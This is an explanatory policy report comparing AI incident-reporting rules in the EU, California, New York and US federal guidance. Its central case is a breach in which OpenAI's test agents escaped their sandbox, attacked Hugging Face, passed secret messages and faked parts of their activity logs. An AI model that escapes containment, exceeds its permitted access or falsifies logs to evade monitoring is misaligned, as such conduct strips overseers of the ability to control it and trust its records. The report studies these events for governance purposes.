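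GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, points out that the EU doesn't require independent investigations of such incidents or routine sharing of the lessons between developers and their competitors. Other companies could therefore remain unaware of how to prevent a similar breach, even after the authorities have been told about the first.

### California's four triggers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect in January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", which have trained or started to train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

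Two of the four triggers depend on the law's definition of catastrophic risk. This is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
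- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The table compares the triggers with what people have reported about the Hugging Face breach.

| Trigger | What the law requires | The breach |
|---|---|---|
| Access to model weights | Someone accesses, changes or steals a frontier model's weights without authorization, and this results in death or bodily injury | No reported injury |
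| Catastrophic harm | Harm results from a catastrophic risk that has materialized | No reported harm near the 50-person or $1 billion level |
| Loss of control | Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury | The agents escaped their test environment, but nobody reported an injury |
| Deception | A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

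At a hearing on August 10, Cal OES official Jonathan Snow said that the breach "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news outlet Mission Local. The agency later said that the law isn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. Under the law's wording, the breach did not meet the triggers for weights, catastrophic harm and loss of control, because each requires a kind of harm that nobody had reported.

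The deception trigger is harder to rule out. It depends on a model's behaviour and the potential harm that behaviour reveals, and doesn't require actual harm. The law excludes only tests designed to elicit deception against the developer. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking ability, so the exclusion probably doesn't apply. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the exclusion more broadly, reporting that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

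There is also evidence of deception. Mission Local reports that investigators found agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking a log is a fairly clear way to subvert monitoring. But Snow may not have known about this, because the investigators published their report in late August, after the hearing.

The remaining condition is that the deception "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". In the quoted remark, Snow doesn't explain how the state applied it. An official could reasonably think that agents looking for the answers to a test were unlikely to cause $1 billion in damage. A critic could reply that hundreds of agents had carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, which is one of the three kinds of conduct in the definition. The critic could add that the agents might have attacked a hospital instead.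 The law has no test for "materially increased", so the wording doesn't settle the question. An incident record with separate entries for concealment and worst credible outcome would contain most of what a lawyer needs here.

California's reporting threshold for stolen weights is even higher than some researchers have described. Gomez and colleagues quote a version that also counts property damage, but that wording comes from the law's whistleblower section, where it helps determine which employees the law protects. If criminals stole a model's weights and used them for a $500 million fraud that injured nobody, the theft would meet the whistleblower definition but not the reporting threshold for stolen weights.

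The law also requires some reporting on potential harm outside incident reports. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must send Cal OES summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a portal that accepts both these summaries and incident reports. A summary might mention a near miss, but the law doesn't require developers to report near misses separately.

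### New York's shorter deadline

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses nearly the same four triggers, according to the New York State Senate's amending bill, *S. 8828*. The governor signed the amendment in March 2026, and the law will take effect on 1 January 2027, as the law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). A second breach like the one at Hugging Face would therefore raise the same question about deception.

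The main difference is the deadline, which is 72 hours instead of 15 days. The 72 hours start when a developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred, or earlier if it learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. So if engineers find convincing evidence on Monday, the company can't delay the deadline by having its lawyers discuss it for a month. The maximum fine for a large developer is $1 million for a first violation, as in California, but $3 million for later ones.

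A short reporting deadline still does little to speed up detection. The false homicide tip from Anthropic's model reached the Philadelphia police in July 2026. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. The police criticized the delay of roughly two months, but most of it came before Anthropic knew about the tip. A deadline that starts at discovery would not have shortened that period, and could even reward a company for not looking for incidents.

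### The federal steps of October 2026

The US federal government moved towards a reporting threshold based on behaviour in October 2026. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a new task force on advanced AI, said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm. At its first formal meeting, it assigned Emil Michael, a senior defence official, to design a process for this. The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, so it is unclear what would happen to a company that refused.

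The next day, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. As Hoefer describes their definition, a "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set, even if nobody outside the company is affected. An action that an attacker directed, for example through hidden instructions in a web page, doesn't count as the primary cause of a control incident.

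This definition requires a record of the agent's instructions and actions, but not of harm. It wouldn't cover most harmful AI systems, such as a biased hiring tool that does exactly what its operator configured it to do. The table gives the likely results under three definitions, assuming the EU's high-risk rules already applied.

| Event | EU serious incident, Article 73 | California critical safety incident | Federal control incident |
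|---|---|---|---|
| A hiring tool rejects thousands of people because of their ethnicity | Yes | No | No |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | No | No, according to state officials | Yes |
| A model files visa applications on a live government website | Probably not | Probably not | Probably |
| Hackers persuade Meta's assistant to hand over Instagram accounts | Probably not | No | No, because outsiders directed it |

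The agencies also define a "control near-miss", an event that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. Unlike most definitions of a near miss, this one covers events that nearly led to a loss of control, whether or not they nearly led to harm. If an agent tries to leave its test environment and a firewall stops it, the attempt could be a control near-miss. If it gets out and does nothing else, that could be a control incident, even though no one was harmed. Adding these near misses to those from a hospital or an airline would combine events that differ greatly in how close they came to injuring someone.

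The practices for companies include keeping tamper-resistant logs, reconstructing what the agents did, finding the root cause and strengthening controls before restarting. They also set up channels for sharing reports with the three agencies. Because the practices are voluntary, the companies with the weakest controls may be the least likely to take part.

### Proposals to report before harm

GovAI recommends making near misses reportable and covering incidents during training, testing and internal use. Either change could have brought the Hugging Face breach within California's law, depending on the wording. GovAI also recommends requiring developers to preserve specified data, identify more reliably which agent did what, and plan how to fix failures. It calls for independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses.

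The investigation of OpenAI's agents shows why investigators should be independent. OpenAI let researchers from METR and Redwood Research investigate only events from June 26 to July 13, although it had detected irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how effectively it responded, according to Mission Local. Their work is useful evidence about what the agents did, but not about whether OpenAI should have stopped them sooner.

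Gomez and colleagues propose a short list of events that governments should escalate internationally even if no harm has followed. They include a model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, the theft of a model's weights, and a developer losing control of its model. The researchers would reserve this treatment for cases that meet three conditions:

- there is little time to intervene;
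- severe, irreversible harm is likely if nobody acts;
- no single organisation can see both the dangerous event and the harm that might follow.

The last condition is a strong reason not to wait for harm before requiring a report, because developers rarely see what happens outside their own systems. Hospitals might treat the victims of a poisoning without knowing that a chatbot had explained how to make the poison. If the law requires a report only after someone connects the poisoning to the chatbot, the report could come too late or not at all. The World Health Organization's rules, which require countries to report even one case of smallpox, are a good precedent.

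The researchers tested eight criteria on ten incidents, which resulted in five escalations, two lower-level alerts and three cases that needed no international response. The sample was small, and the researchers made the judgements themselves. The test suggests that the criteria are usable, but it is weaker evidence that they would catch most dangerous events.

Gomez and colleagues also criticize laws that assess each incident separately. EU rules require financial companies to combine related computer incidents that have the same cause. An AI regulator could do the same with a thousand small frauds made possible by one faulty safeguard. For continuous harms, such as distress among chatbot users, Gomez and colleagues suggest reporting an abnormal change in the rate. If 7 in 10,000 users normally show signs of a crisis, for example, a rise to 10 in 10,000 might trigger a report. Companies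 would have to agree on what counts as a sign and measure it consistently.

### The case against earlier triggers

The most practical objection to a duty to report every attempt to cross a boundary is over-reporting. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs after the Hugging Face breach. If 1% of those runs had included such an attempt, Anthropic alone would have had to file about 1,400 reports, and officials might have missed the few that mattered.

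A regulator could avoid most of this by requiring individual reports for only a short list of events, such as an agent entering another organisation's system, and annual totals for routine blocked attempts. California also shows the problem with setting the threshold too high. According to Mission Local, its law covered neither the OpenAI breach nor the similar incidents that other companies disclosed. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law. With so few reportable events, an absence of reports could mean that companies are either obeying the law or ignoring it.

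Self-incrimination is harder to deal with. Hoefer notes that a candid report can show when a company discovered a failure, what its engineers knew and which safeguards fell short. That information would help a prosecutor or someone suing the company. This is a realistic worry, since California's attorney general has announced an investigation into the OpenAI breach.

Keeping reports confidential solves only part of the problem. The California Legislature exempted them from public records requests, but the attorney general, who can sue companies under the same law, may still see them. GovAI suggests testing a "safe harbor", which would give companies some legal protection for early, candid reports. It would be better to protect the report than the conduct, because otherwise a reckless company could escape punishment by reporting what it did. Under that rule, a prosecutor couldn't use a prompt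 report as evidence but could still use logs and witnesses.

Critics can also object that "what could have happened" is too vague for a law that carries fines, because a company can't be sure whether regulators will later consider a blocked attack potentially catastrophic. But existing thresholds are often vague too. Gomez and colleagues point out that developers have no measurable test for "serious harm" to health, and California's deception trigger already depends on potential harm.

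The best compromise is probably to base the duty to report on something observable, and use potential harm to decide how urgently officials respond. A company can usually tell from its logs whether an agent left its test environment. It takes longer to assess whether the agent could have caused a disaster, and the company and the regulator may disagree. Under this approach, the company would have to report any escape, and would not break the law by underestimating the danger.

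### Which remedy fits which record

The separate fields are also useful after a report arrives, because they suggest different remedies:

| What the record contains | First remedies to consider | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A person deliberately caused harm | Account suspensions, tighter access and a police investigation | Hackers sell stolen Instagram accounts |
| Nobody wanted the harm, but a system or procedure failed | Better design, testing and training | A lawyer files an invented citation without checking it |
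| High potential harm, but no realized harm | Inspection of the barriers and a search for the same weakness elsewhere | Researchers find an exposed database of access tokens |

Deliberate misuse often calls for design changes as well. Police might arrest the Instagram hackers, but other people could take over accounts in the same way until Meta restricted the assistant's permissions. Incidents involving AI agents can also need more than one kind of response. Nobody at OpenAI wanted its agents to attack Hugging Face, so investigating the agents' operators for theft would make little sense without further evidence. But the agents could look for another way out, so OpenAI needs access controls as well as better training.

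The new EU ban on AI-made intimate images without consent uses aims more directly than the EU's reporting rules do. It covers providers whose systems are intended to make such images, and providers whose systems foreseeably make them because the systems lack reasonable safeguards. The European Parliament and Council limited the ban on users to those who use a system in order to make such images, and excluded accidental generation. An investigator would therefore need separate entries for the provider's intended purpose, the safeguards and the user's aim, because a single "intentional" code could lead the investigator to blame the wrong party.

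An aim can also matter when an AI system causes no harm. In one case Gomez and colleagues examined, OpenAI allegedly failed to alert authorities after its systems flagged violent conversations with a user who later carried out a school shooting. Under the researchers' criteria, the case required no international response, because the AI was a possible way to detect the danger, not a cause of the attack. That result is sensible for AI incident rules, but it leaves open whether companies should have a separate duty to warn the police about users. Such a duty would need its own threshold and privacy protections, since many people write about violence they never intend to commit.

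Inspection has the weakest legal basis of the three remedies. Article 73 requires a provider to investigate after it reports a serious incident, which normally means after harm. Until it has informed the authorities, the provider also may not alter the system in ways that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Neither duty applies under Article 73 when a system nearly kills someone. Another part of the Act still requires the provider to keep the system's logs, but it could alter the system before anyone had established what went wrong. Extending the rule on preserving evidence to serious near misses would cost much less than fully investigating each one, and would let an inspector check later whether the barrier had worked or the company had been lucky.
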